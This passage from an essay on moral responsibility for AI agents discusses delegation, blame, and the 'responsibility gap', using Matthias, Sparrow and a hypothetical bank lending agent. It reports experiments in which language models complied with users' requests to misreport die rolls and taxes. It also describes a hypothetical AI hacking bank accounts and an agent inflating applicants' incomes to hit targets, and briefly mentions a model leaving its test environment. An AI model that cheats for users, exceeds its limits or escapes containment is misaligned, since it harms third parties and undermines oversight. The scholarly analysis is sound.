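Nyholm then classes the car's driving as a collaboration under human supervision, since the car chooses neither its destination nor the traffic rules. He compares it to a child raking leaves when her father has asked her to and checks that she does it his way. The father and child are working together, even if she does all the raking. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is instead doing something of her own. To find the responsible party, Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but we would hold the adult responsible, because the adult started the robbery, supervises it and is the only fully responsible agent of the two.

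Two crashes in 2016 show that different parties can supervise an automated car. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, Google admitted to "some responsibility". When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck and the man inside died, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks either answer can fit, depending on who supervises the car. If the traveller watches the road and stands ready to take over, the traveller is the responsible partner. If engineers monitor the car and keep updating it to drive as they think it should, responsibility lies mainly with them. His verdict on the traveller assumes that the person really is supervising, and a company can't ensure that by stating it in a manual.

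For harder cases, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch what it does, and who understands, at least in outline, how it works. Ownership and professional roles also matter. In the bank, the answers could easily be different people. The agent follows the loan officer's policy, the developer's engineers understand the model, and the technology department can switch it off. Nyholm sees this difficulty in his own example of a private car, where the owner chooses the destination and the manufacturer determines how the car gets there, but he does not try to resolve it. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that worries about missing responsibility remain justified when several people contribute to an outcome without obviously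 collaborating. This could happen in the bank, where the loan officer may never have met the engineers whose defaults shape her agent's decisions.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, challenges the idea of collaboration itself. He relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, such as going for a walk. Each person must intend that they walk together, partly because the other intends it too. Their plans must be compatible, and both must know all of this. A passenger in a self-driving car, however, may intend only to use the car to get home, while the car has only the goal of reaching an address. The journey goes just as well without either having an intention about what "we" are doing. Köhler argues that adding a chain of command does not help, because a superior and a subordinate who act together still need the shared intention.

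Köhler proposes that people use AI agents as instruments, as they use horses and guard dogs, which are also agents of a limited kind. Under existing norms, a guard dog's trainer must prepare it properly and warn buyers of the risks, and its handler must keep it from harming bystanders. He would hold AI developers and users to stricter norms, since they have more control over an AI system than anyone has over a dog.

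Köhler seems right that a car and its passenger need not share an intention, but Nyholm's questions about who can stop the machine and who understands it matter just as much if the machine is an instrument. The dog is also a better model than the hammer, because a handler who chose to bring the dog can be responsible for a bite he did not choose. The comparison works less well for answerability, because nobody asks the handler for the dog's reasons. A baker who has lost her loan wants to know what counted against her, and the bank would not answer that by saying only that it had trained and supervised its agent with due care.

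### Ten rolls of a die

All these writers leave responsibility with people, but people who delegate may not act as if they are responsible. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so participants earned 35 cents if they reported honestly and 60 if they reported a six every time.

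The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine, in one of three ways, to report for them.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Machine with explicit rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine with training examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
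| Machine with a general goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, one group again reported its own rolls, but the roughly 600 people in the three machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment, so being made to use the machine does not explain the dishonesty.

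Köbis and colleagues had predicted most of this pattern. People avoid cheating partly because they dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and a dial lets them cause a false report without stating one. The researchers had not predicted the drop from 95% to 75% under explicit rules. A participant who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" cannot plausibly deny asking for a false report, so deniability cannot be the whole explanation. Giving one dishonest instruction may also be easier than telling up to ten lies in a row.

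The 15% figure is close to the 14% expected if people had set the dial at random, since only one of its seven notches counted as honest. But too many people cheated to the fullest extent for the settings to have been random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this group did so. That is more than a quarter of the whole group, compared with the seventh expected by chance. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

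The next experiments replaced the dial with ordinary language. Each of 390 participants wrote instructions for a human delegate and for a machine. Participants described about 25% of these instructions as asking for some cheating, which is close to the rate under explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. They could have written something as vague as "make as much as you can", but most did not. Part of the dial's effect may therefore come from offering profit as a ready-made setting. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

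However, human and machine delegates responded very differently to instructions to cheat. Both carried out honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When told to cheat fully, 42% of human delegates complied, although they stood to earn a bonus for following instructions. GPT-4, then a leading language model from OpenAI, complied 93% of the time. The gap persisted when the researchers gave humans the instructions meant for machines and vice versa, so the wording of the instructions did not explain it.

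In a tax version of the experiment, cheating took money from a charity. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human delegates complied with 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61%. In this version, people did ask machines to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 82.9% of income on average, compared with 85.0% for human delegates. The difference is small, though Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points would be a large sum across a whole tax system.

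Tomašev and colleagues use a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without scrutiny. In an AI system, safety training and standing instructions set the limits of this zone. For the models in these experiments, instructions to lie about a die roll fell well within it.

Köbis and colleagues then tested three warnings meant to reduce cheating. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the last prohibited misreporting. They placed each warning either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. Without any warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations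 of warning and placement. The other three mostly kept cheating unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. In the tax version, the prohibition in that position again worked best, but other warnings placed there also made every model except Llama mostly honest.

Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates do not describe the products on sale now. The best safeguard, however, is likely to remain hard to apply. It specified the exact wrongdoing, so somebody had to anticipate it. It was also part of the user's message, and a user who wants to cheat will not add it. The deployer would have to add it automatically, for every kind of cheating its customers might attempt.

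Delegation also makes people less generous when the delegate is human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose delegates to share out money for them and tended to pick those who would give away least. In contrast, the paper reports that people became more cooperative when they handed the decision to an artificial agent in a collective risk dilemma, where a group must contribute enough to avert a loss for everyone. One plausible reason is that players who give their instructions in advance can't back out when others look stingy. If so, delegating to a machine can help people keep to a good intention, though it can also help them hide a bad one.

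After trying delegation, 74% of participants in Köbis and colleagues' study said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. The researchers suggest that always offering people the option to do a task themselves, or making it the default, could reduce dishonesty.

### Feeling responsible

The dial users were responsible for the false reports whether or not they felt responsible. Feeling responsible is a state of mind, being blamed depends on other people, and being responsible depends on what someone did, knew and could control. In an experiment by Wegner and colleagues, each participant stood with her arms at her sides while an experimenter behind her reached through the sleeves of her smock. Participants who heard matching instructions before each movement reported some sense of control over the experimenter's arms. If the experimenter had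 broken a vase, those participants might have felt responsible for it even though they weren't.

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) describe that experiment in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, their study of people who tell a computer to do something. Psychologists use "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling an event through one's own actions. They often measure it indirectly, by how people judge time intervals. Someone who deliberately presses a key that causes a tone tends to judge the gap between the two as shorter than it was. If the movement was involuntary, she tends to judge the gap as longer. Researchers can also ask people afterwards whether they caused the outcome.

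In the first of two online experiments, participants gave a general instruction by pressing the space bar or a specific one by pressing an arrow key. The computer then spoke a command in a synthetic voice, and an outcome followed. The second experiment used a game to make the outcome matter more to players, and also asked for their considered judgement. People had a sense of agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome. They still judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific.

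People feel a similar loss of agency when they delegate to another person. In a study by Pfister and colleagues, which Didion and colleagues used as the model for their first experiment, a leader pressed a key to tell a follower to press a second key. The leader felt agency over the follower's action, but neither person felt agency over the result. The feeling can also weaken when a machine only assists. In an earlier study, Coyle and colleagues found that a little computer assistance left people's sense of agency intact, while a lot weakened it, even when the assistance helped them reach their goals.

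These experiments involve key presses and estimates of very short intervals, which are very different from decisions such as refusing someone a loan. Judging that one caused something is also weaker than accepting that one must answer for it. Still, the experiments cast doubt on any plan that relies on delegators to feel uneasy at the right moment. Didion and colleagues recommend systems that prompt people to stop and judge their own responsibility. Köbis and colleagues also asked their participants about moral emotions and found no clear pattern. Their results are consistent with the idea that delegation eases the discomfort of cheating, but what participants said they felt doesn't directly support it.

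### Whom other people blame

An onlooker may see things differently from the person who gave the instruction. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment (2026)* describes an experiment in which 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, a harmless goal that the system pursued by hacking into bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user (average ratings of 78.4 and 45) and also saw it as more of a cause (80.4 and 42.2). Their ratings varied more for the user than for the AI, so they disagreed more about how far someone should answer for an open-ended goal.

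People blamed computers long before anyone could give a computer an open-ended goal. *Who Is to Blame?* cites work by Friedman in which American students held computers responsible when something went wrong, and work by Serenko in which users held a virtual assistant more responsible when it appeared more autonomous. If that still holds, a company could shift blame away from itself by making its product seem more autonomous, without changing who controls it.

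The bank-hacking experiment compared blame for only the user and the AI, leaving out the companies that built and sold the system. Some of the AI's 78.4 might have gone to a developer if the story had mentioned one. Blaming the AI also does little for the people whose accounts it emptied, since it has no money to repay them and owes them no apology. If the public is satisfied with blaming the machine, the people who set the goal and built the system may never have to explain themselves.

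### Credit for good results

In other cases the user is still blamed for bad output but gets little credit for good output. Suppose a student has a language model write her essay. If the essay is excellent, her teacher will give her little credit because she did not do the thinking. If it contains an invented quotation, he will blame her as if she had invented it herself. In 2023 the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Nyholm, named this the credit-blame asymmetry of generative AI.

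The asymmetry arises because credit usually depends on a person's own effort, skill or other contribution, and the machine has supplied much of that. The person can still deserve blame just for neglecting something, such as checking a quotation before handing in the essay, and using AI makes that neglect no easier to excuse.

This can be fair, since the student could have checked. A user can also still deserve credit for choosing a good aim or checking carefully. Jarred Sumner, for example, earned praise for how he ran the translation of Bun. But an employee who expects to be fully blamed for failures and not thanked for successes has a reason to avoid a useful system, or to use it without telling anyone.

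Participants in the bank-hacking experiment blamed the user less than the AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the asymmetry, which is mainly a claim about what users deserve, because the experiment measured what observers gave them. The student's case is also different, because she presents the essay as her own work and can read it first, whereas the user in the story asked for money and had no say in how the system got it.

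### The officer who sets only a goal

Suppose the loan officer tells her agent to increase small-business lending by a fifth and keep losses under 3%, but gives it no lending policy. The agent finds that more applications pass the bank's checks if it records one-off payments as regular income. Lending rises, and some owners end up with debts they cannot repay.

She may well not feel responsible, because she gave a general instruction many steps before the harm. In the experiments by Didion and colleagues, even people's considered judgement that they had caused an outcome depended on a specific instruction. If newspapers report the harm, readers may be more inclined to blame the AI than her. Neither her feelings nor the readers' reaction settles whether she is responsible.

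How much she is to blame depends on what she knew or should have known. If she set a target alone because she preferred not to know how the agent would meet it, she is in much the same position as the participants who turned the dial to "maximize profit". If it never occurred to her that the agent might inflate incomes, she has a better excuse, but it is still weak, because human sales staff under pressure to meet targets have inflated figures too, and an experienced lender should know that. Either way, she must be able to explain why she set that target without a rule for recording income.

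She has also lost a safeguard that she may never have noticed. A human clerk told to inflate the figures might have refused, as most of the human delegates did when told to cheat in full. A clerk given only the target might have asked whether she meant him to count a one-off payment as income. With an agent that complies more readily, she has to anticipate such objections herself, for instance by forbidding it to record any payment as regular unless it recurs. That takes up some of the time she saved by delegating. It also leaves the bank with a written record of her instructions, which could be used to defend her or to incriminate her.

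The bank is also responsible, and not only for choosing the software. If it pays her by loan volume without asking how she achieves it, it has given her a goal without rules, just as she did with the agent.

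## The argument that no one is responsible for what a learning machine does

The loan officer has only a weak excuse if her agent inflates incomes to meet her target, but she would have a much better one if it did something that no lender had ever seen and its developer could not have predicted. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines are bound to do such things, and that it would then be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

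Matthias starts with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer passes control to the operator by explaining in a manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that. Sometimes neither is at fault. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Matthias would blame nobody, and society would bear the cost.

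He then supposes that the vehicle can learn. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its own route. If it falls into a hole, no command from the technician sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. He also imagines a robot dog that runs into a child after discovering that galloping saves its battery.

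His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack that control and knowledge over particular things it does.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So no one is responsible for those things.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines or accept a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He thinks giving them up is unrealistic, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for simple programs that people can verify. He therefore wants society to find a way to deal with the gap, both in moral practice and in law.

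### Sparrow's version for weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) argues for giving up such machines, at least in war. He imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI made no targeting error. It detected that the soldiers were surrendering and bombed them anyway, for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

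Sparrow considers whom to try instead. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer gave the system its orders, but those orders did not determine what it did. Sparrow doesn't think anyone could try the machine either, because punishment requires someone who can suffer. An army could dock its wages or switch it off, but a victim's relatives would hardly feel that it had been punished.

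He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not control them, but do not understand enough to be fully responsible themselves.

Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks that killing people without this responsibility treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. This conclusion depends on an extra premise about what justice in war requires, so it would not rule out a lift that learns.

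### Control at the time and control beforehand

A driver who knows she has epilepsy may be responsible if she has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, but she knew the risk and chose to drive. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, uses this case to argue, against Matthias and Sparrow, that a person who knowingly sets events in motion can be responsible for them even if she cannot influence them afterwards. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows responsibility back to an earlier choice. With a learning machine, that choice is usually the decision to deploy it.

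Matthias anticipates the objection in a footnote. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point" from responsibility for the executive's wait. He adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell.

His distinction matters less than he suggests. We blame the driver for the cyclist's injury as well as for getting into the car, at least if her doctor had told her not to drive. But if she had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had cleared her, most people would excuse her, because she made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. Tracing blame back to an earlier choice is justified only if the person was in some way at fault in making it.

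The handbook chapter goes further, claiming that anyone who takes a risk accepts responsibility for it, in the sense of becoming a candidate for punishment. That seems too strong. Drivers know that cars can kill people, but a careful driver whose well-maintained brakes fail is not to blame. The claim is more plausible if responsibility means answerability, since she still owes the victim an account of what happened, or liability, since the law may make her pay damages.

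The chapter also uses the example of child soldiers, but reaches the opposite conclusion from Sparrow. If an officer arms a child and the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible. They are surely right, but the case is an easy one for tracing because arming a child is already wrong. An officer who deploys a thoroughly tested weapon in a place with no civilians nearby may have done nothing wrong.

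The military prefers to treat autonomous weapons like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the firing is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed when he was writing, but thinks it odd for more advanced ones, because it treats their autonomy as mere inaccuracy when their makers advertise them as more precise. However, if a weapon hits the intended target more often, the officer has more influence over who dies. Sparrow's argument depends on the weapon choosing its targets in a sense that removes her influence, and he admits that this sense remains "somewhat mysterious".

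### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Matthias supports the claim about missing knowledge and control with a short history of programming. Early programmers wrote every instruction and could find every error. Expert systems, which came later, follow long lists of explicit rules in an order that their programmers may not know, though people can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers, so its makers can only test it and watch how it behaves. A machine that uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, may keep learning while it works. Mistakes are then a necessary part of its operation, and earlier tests may no longer show how it behaves.

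A person can't always supervise the machine either. Running sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower involves too many quick decisions for anyone to check. Matthias also discusses a system for detecting lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. He points out that nobody would need the system if an expert could check every diagnosis.

A deployer can remove one of these sources of surprise by freezing a system once it has passed its tests. Freezing makes the tests more informative, but it doesn't make the table of numbers any easier to interpret.

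People can still foresee that a system will be unpredictable, and often in what way. The occupant of a self-driving car cannot know when it will make a mistake, but she can know that it might hit a cyclist, as *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out. Matthias considers this reply and accepts that a maker may know that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, but he says that such a figure does not guarantee against errors and so is not "a useful answer to the responsibility question".

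It is very useful for deciding what precautions to take, though it may not settle whom to blame for the executive's wait. The designers of the cancer system made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. A clinic that knows this can arrange a second test before it tells a patient that she has cancer or starts treatment. Matthias says the programmer isn't responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew of the limitation, and that society as a whole has chosen to use a risky technology. In practice, a particular clinic or health ministry makes that choice, and a patient can ask it why it used the system without a second test.

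Similarly, a person is negligent if she takes less care than a reasonable person would in her position, even if she didn't foresee the particular harm. A builder who leaves a trench uncovered overnight is negligent even though he doesn't know whether anyone will fall into it. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, an article on medical AI, accordingly includes "should know" in the knowledge condition for responsibility. If Matthias's first premise requires actual knowledge of the particular outcome, it would excuse the builder, so it is false. If it requires only that a person should have known about the risk of harm, many people who deploy learning machines will meet that requirement.

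Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply this reasoning to a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. She is culpable because she should have known better. They think it is more controversial to say that the developers, who have less power over such decisions, are culpable too.

Some harms will still surprise everyone, and the handbook chapter concedes that a responsibility gap may exist where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report the legal scholar Ryan Calo's warning that usual legal assumptions about foresight may not fit machines with emergent behaviour. But fewer harms are surprising as experience grows. After the 2026 Hugging Face incident, for example, a developer can hardly say that nobody had thought a model might leave its test environment.

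### Blaming the machine

The premise that a machine cannot be responsible has had more support than the others, but *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* objects to it and notes that writers on responsibility gaps mean different things by blame. Sparrow, for example, is mainly concerned with whether a machine can deserve punishment. Someone who uses "blameworthy" in a less demanding sense could accept everything he says about suffering and still consider a machine blameworthy.

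The handbook chapter accepts that current machines cannot be responsible, but does not rule out that future machines could be. It describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's nerve cells one at a time with microchips that do exactly the same job. If the person can still feel pain at the end, then being made of silicon does not by itself prevent feeling. But feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine responsible, since a dog can feel pain and nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

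Sparrow points out that a robot that could really suffer, and so deserve punishment, would also be a moral person. An army would have to care about the robot's death as much as a human soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to die in place of people.

Another possibility is that AI systems could be responsible in the way organisations are, an idea that *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* attributes to the philosopher Christian List. However, an organisation can pay, apologise and change its rules, which a lending agent cannot do without people behind it.

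Those who accept the premise still have to decide which people are responsible. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* treats machines as "a-responsible", neither responsible nor irresponsible, but leaves open which people are responsible and whether they always can be.

Blaming the machine would not excuse the people involved. Sparrow assumes that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does, but this isn't true even when the agent is a person. A gang leader who orders a killing is responsible for it along with the killer, even though the killer could have refused.

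### Accidents and gaps

Nobody was to blame for the loss of either Mars vehicle, yet Matthias finds a responsibility gap only in the case of the one that learned. He calls the sandstorm case, in which the technician was steering, an accident and thinks it fair that society should bear the cost. To show that the learning vehicle is different, he needs the unstated premise that its fall calls for someone to blame.

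Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, build this premise into their definition of a responsibility gap, which exists only if a machine or organisation did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue there are no such cases. Sometimes everyone has a good excuse, so the harm was an accident and blame isn't fitting. In other cases someone is indirectly to blame, like a man who is too drunk to control himself but could have stopped drinking earlier. Their earlier article *The risks of autonomous machines* lists the people who might be indirectly to blame: designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators.

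This is a strong objection to the claim that blame is due but no one can justly be blamed. In Sparrow's story, someone seems to be to blame for the bombing because he describes it as deliberate. But he also denies that the machine is a moral agent. If he is right, its "decision" to kill is no more a crime than a child's would be, and the blame must be for something an adult did.

The objection is less convincing when blame comes in degrees. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people intuitively think there should be. Suppose an engineer skips one routine test and, through a chain of unlikely events, a hundred people die. The engineer is to blame, but only for skipping a test. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention that one could define gaps by degree, but they define them as all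 or nothing, and their two replies work best on that definition. A defender could still say that the engineer is slightly to blame and the rest is bad luck, which may be true but will not satisfy everyone.

The ethicist Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a technological gap for a different reason. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he opposes both those who would halt AI because of the gap and those who hope to bridge it. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technologies. On this view, people settle who should answer for a harm partly by responding to it and asking for reasons, not by consulting a fixed list of conditions and finding that nobody meets them. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* develops the point about demanding answers. When a friend's carelessness upsets us, telling him so may lead to an apology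 and better behaviour in future.

This describes how people often come to take responsibility, and it helps explain why companies answer for products whose behaviour surprised them. But it doesn't show that the right person will answer. Under a flexible practice, people can also blame a scapegoat, and we need something like the control and knowledge conditions to explain why that is wrong. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces this disagreement to an older one about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment. If that is correct, discoveries about machines will not settle the disagreement.

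### Many hands

On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and someone else had not checked them. The ship was unstable, and its designers had provided no light to warn the captain that the doors were open. The handbook chapter uses the disaster to illustrate the problem of many hands, which also arose with the Therac-25. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to say who is responsible for what, and to what extent.

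The chapter argues that this is a problem of knowledge rather than a responsibility gap, because several people were responsible for the sinking even if nobody could work out their exact shares. It compares the case to stepping in chewing gum on the pavement, where whoever dropped the gum is to blame but is long gone.

That fits the ferry, where at least some of the individual failures were serious. In other cases, each contribution may be too small to deserve any blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe how trivial lapses in a company could add up to a serious wrong. Even the most thorough investigation would then find no culprit among the staff. Some philosophers respond that the company itself is to blame, since it can make decisions that none of its members directly supports, and can respond to moral reasons. A bank that deploys a lending agent can respond to moral reasons, although the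 agent itself cannot.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies and companies can produce gaps in culpability without any AI, and they trace discussion of the problem back to 1980. AI adds more people and organisations, any of which may be unable to see what the rest have done. A car with automated driving, for example, may involve a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, the other drivers whose data trained it, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers.

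*Find the Gap* adds that people inside such systems often do not hold roles in which the people they might harm could demand answers from them. An engineer whom patients never meet or know by name will rarely have to explain anything to them. According to *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, gaps arise from how people structure delegation, not from complexity itself. An organisation could therefore prevent some gaps by deciding in advance who answers for which part, even if the technology stays as complex.

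### Four gaps with different causes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide Matthias's responsibility gap into four gaps because "responsibility" has several senses. Only the culpability gap matches his argument, and even that gap has causes other than machine learning.

| Gap | What people lack | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone rightly open to blame | AI makes outcomes harder to predict and control, and more people take part, so more of them have a good excuse |
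| Moral accountability | The ability to explain their reasons to one another | Opaque models, long chains of decisions and trade secrecy |
| Public accountability | An official explanation of public decisions | Discretion moves to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors, whose work the public rarely sees |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of their duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | Unclear professional roles, poor training and pressure from superiors |

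Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know that they must obey international law but break it anyway, because nobody has trained them properly or because their superiors press them to use the weapon.

The four are not all gaps in the same sense. When culpability is missing, nobody deserves blame, but when active responsibility is missing, the soldiers still have a duty and are failing in it. Likewise, the doctor who cannot explain an AI system's diagnosis still owes the patient an answer. The soldiers and the doctor have responsibilities that they cannot or will not meet, so their cases do not support Matthias's conclusion that no one is responsible.

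Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the division to criticise three responses. They call Matthias and Sparrow fatalists, who treat the gap as new and impossible to close. They argue that fatalists consider only culpability, and mainly one reason why it may be absent.

Deflationists hold that the gap is nothing new and no real problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, for example, point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this. They would accept it for AI too, as long as the risk of failure was as low as technology allows and no individual bore an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but object that nobody has yet worked out what reasonable care means for AI, the way engineers have for bridges. A system's users may not even be able to tell that it discriminates. Santoni de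 Sio and Mecacci also worry that "as low as technology allows" leaves the decision to engineers, who may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree. Courts have met the same difficulty in medicine, and have begun to rely less exclusively on doctors' opinions of what counts as negligence.

Solutionism is the belief that a single new tool will close the gap. One such tool is explainable AI, whose workings people can study and understand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that it is not enough, because experts might explain a crash months later that nobody could have predicted. They add that it is not always necessary, because a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be culpable for the civilians it kills, however opaque the weapon is. Another tool is strict liability. This would help the victims, but a rich company might just pay, and strict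 liability would not address reckless conduct that happened to hurt no one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to design technology and institutions together for meaningful human control.

Their criticism of solutionism is fair when applied to people who think compensation settles the matter, but few people think that, and they acknowledge that many writers knowingly address only part of the problem. Their reply to the deflationists is more important because it replaces the question of whether anyone can be responsible with the question of what care to require, which regulators and professions can work on.

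### Veluwenkamp's two replacements

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Herman Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and that two more precise concepts should replace it. The first is an epistemic responsibility gap, which is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. The second is a control misalignment, in which control is not where it should be.

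The ferry and the chewing gum both involve epistemic gaps. A company can prevent such gaps by keeping records, and an investigator can use records to narrow them. Control misalignments call for changes before anything goes wrong. His paper with Hindriks describes a related problem, the "control gap", in which a machine has the power to affect people but lacks the sensitivity to moral reasons that such power requires. A lending agent would have such a gap if it could refuse thousands of people but could not detect that it was treating some of them unfairly. They argue that people have a duty to close control gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable, for example through safety engineering or human control.

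A regulator can do nothing with the conclusion that no one is responsible, but she can respond to a control misalignment by demanding better records or moving a decision to someone able to make it well. Describing the problem this way also lets people discuss dangerous machines without assigning blame, since a control misalignment can exist for years before it hurts anyone.

The two new terms do not obviously cover a harm whose cause everyone knows but for which no individual deserves much blame. If Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right that such harms are simply accidents, this omission doesn't matter. But someone who believes that many tiny faults can add up to a serious wrong will want to keep a name for it.

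### A pattern nobody foresaw

Suppose the loan officer's agent keeps learning from repayments. It finds that businesses that have recently changed banks default more often, and starts refusing them loans. Then a rival bank closes its branches in one valley, and hundreds of local firms have to move their accounts. Within two months the agent refuses sixty sound businesses there. Nobody at the bank or the developer had thought of this pattern.

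The officer did not refuse these firms, and nothing in her policy mentioned changes of bank. She had no control over the individual decisions. But somebody had decided that the agent should keep learning and that its refusals should go out without review. Whoever made those choices could have required the agent to send any refusal based on a newly discovered pattern for review.

No one knew about the valley either, but lenders do know that a sign of risk can be accurate in general and wrong about a particular group. A bank that lets software find new signs should expect it to make this kind of mistake sometimes. The bank could compare refusal rates by area each week and have staff decide a sample of files again. If a manager dropped these checks to save money, she is to blame for the refusals they would have prevented, even though she had never heard of the valley. The officer shares the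 blame if she knew nobody was checking and kept quiet.

Suppose that the bank did make these checks, noticed the valley after two weeks and reopened the files. No one, including the agent, seems to be to blame for the first few refusals. A careful human clerk might have drawn the same mistaken conclusion from the same figures. The bank still owes each owner an explanation and a fresh decision.

The awkward case lies between these two. The developer switched continuous learning on by default, and the bank's technology department left it on. The officer never asked about it, and her manager cut the weekly sample from fifty files to thirty. Each lapse was small and easy to excuse, but together they caused sixty businesses to lose their loans. If organisations can deserve blame, we can blame the bank as a whole, but no member of staff deserves blame in proportion to the harm.

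Matthias's argument therefore survives as a claim about individuals' culpability for particular outcomes. A learning machine can do serious harm for which no individual is to blame, or not to a degree that matches the harm. The argument does not show that no one is responsible in any sense, because people chose to deploy the machine and owe an account of that choice. Nor does it show that gaps in culpability must become more common as machines become more autonomous, since their number depends on what deployers check and on what experience has taught them to expect. The bank can plead ignorance about the valley the first time, but if the agent makes the same mistake when another branch closes a year later, everyone who read the report on the first sixty refusals should have foreseen it.

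## Whether a responsibility gap would matter, and whether people can fill it

Suppose the bank's lending agent has refused sixty sound businesses in one valley, and nobody at the bank or the developer did anything bad enough to deserve blame. The owners may want someone to be angry with, but they may also want things that don't require a culprit, such as money for the damage, an explanation, and some assurance that the bank will take more care.

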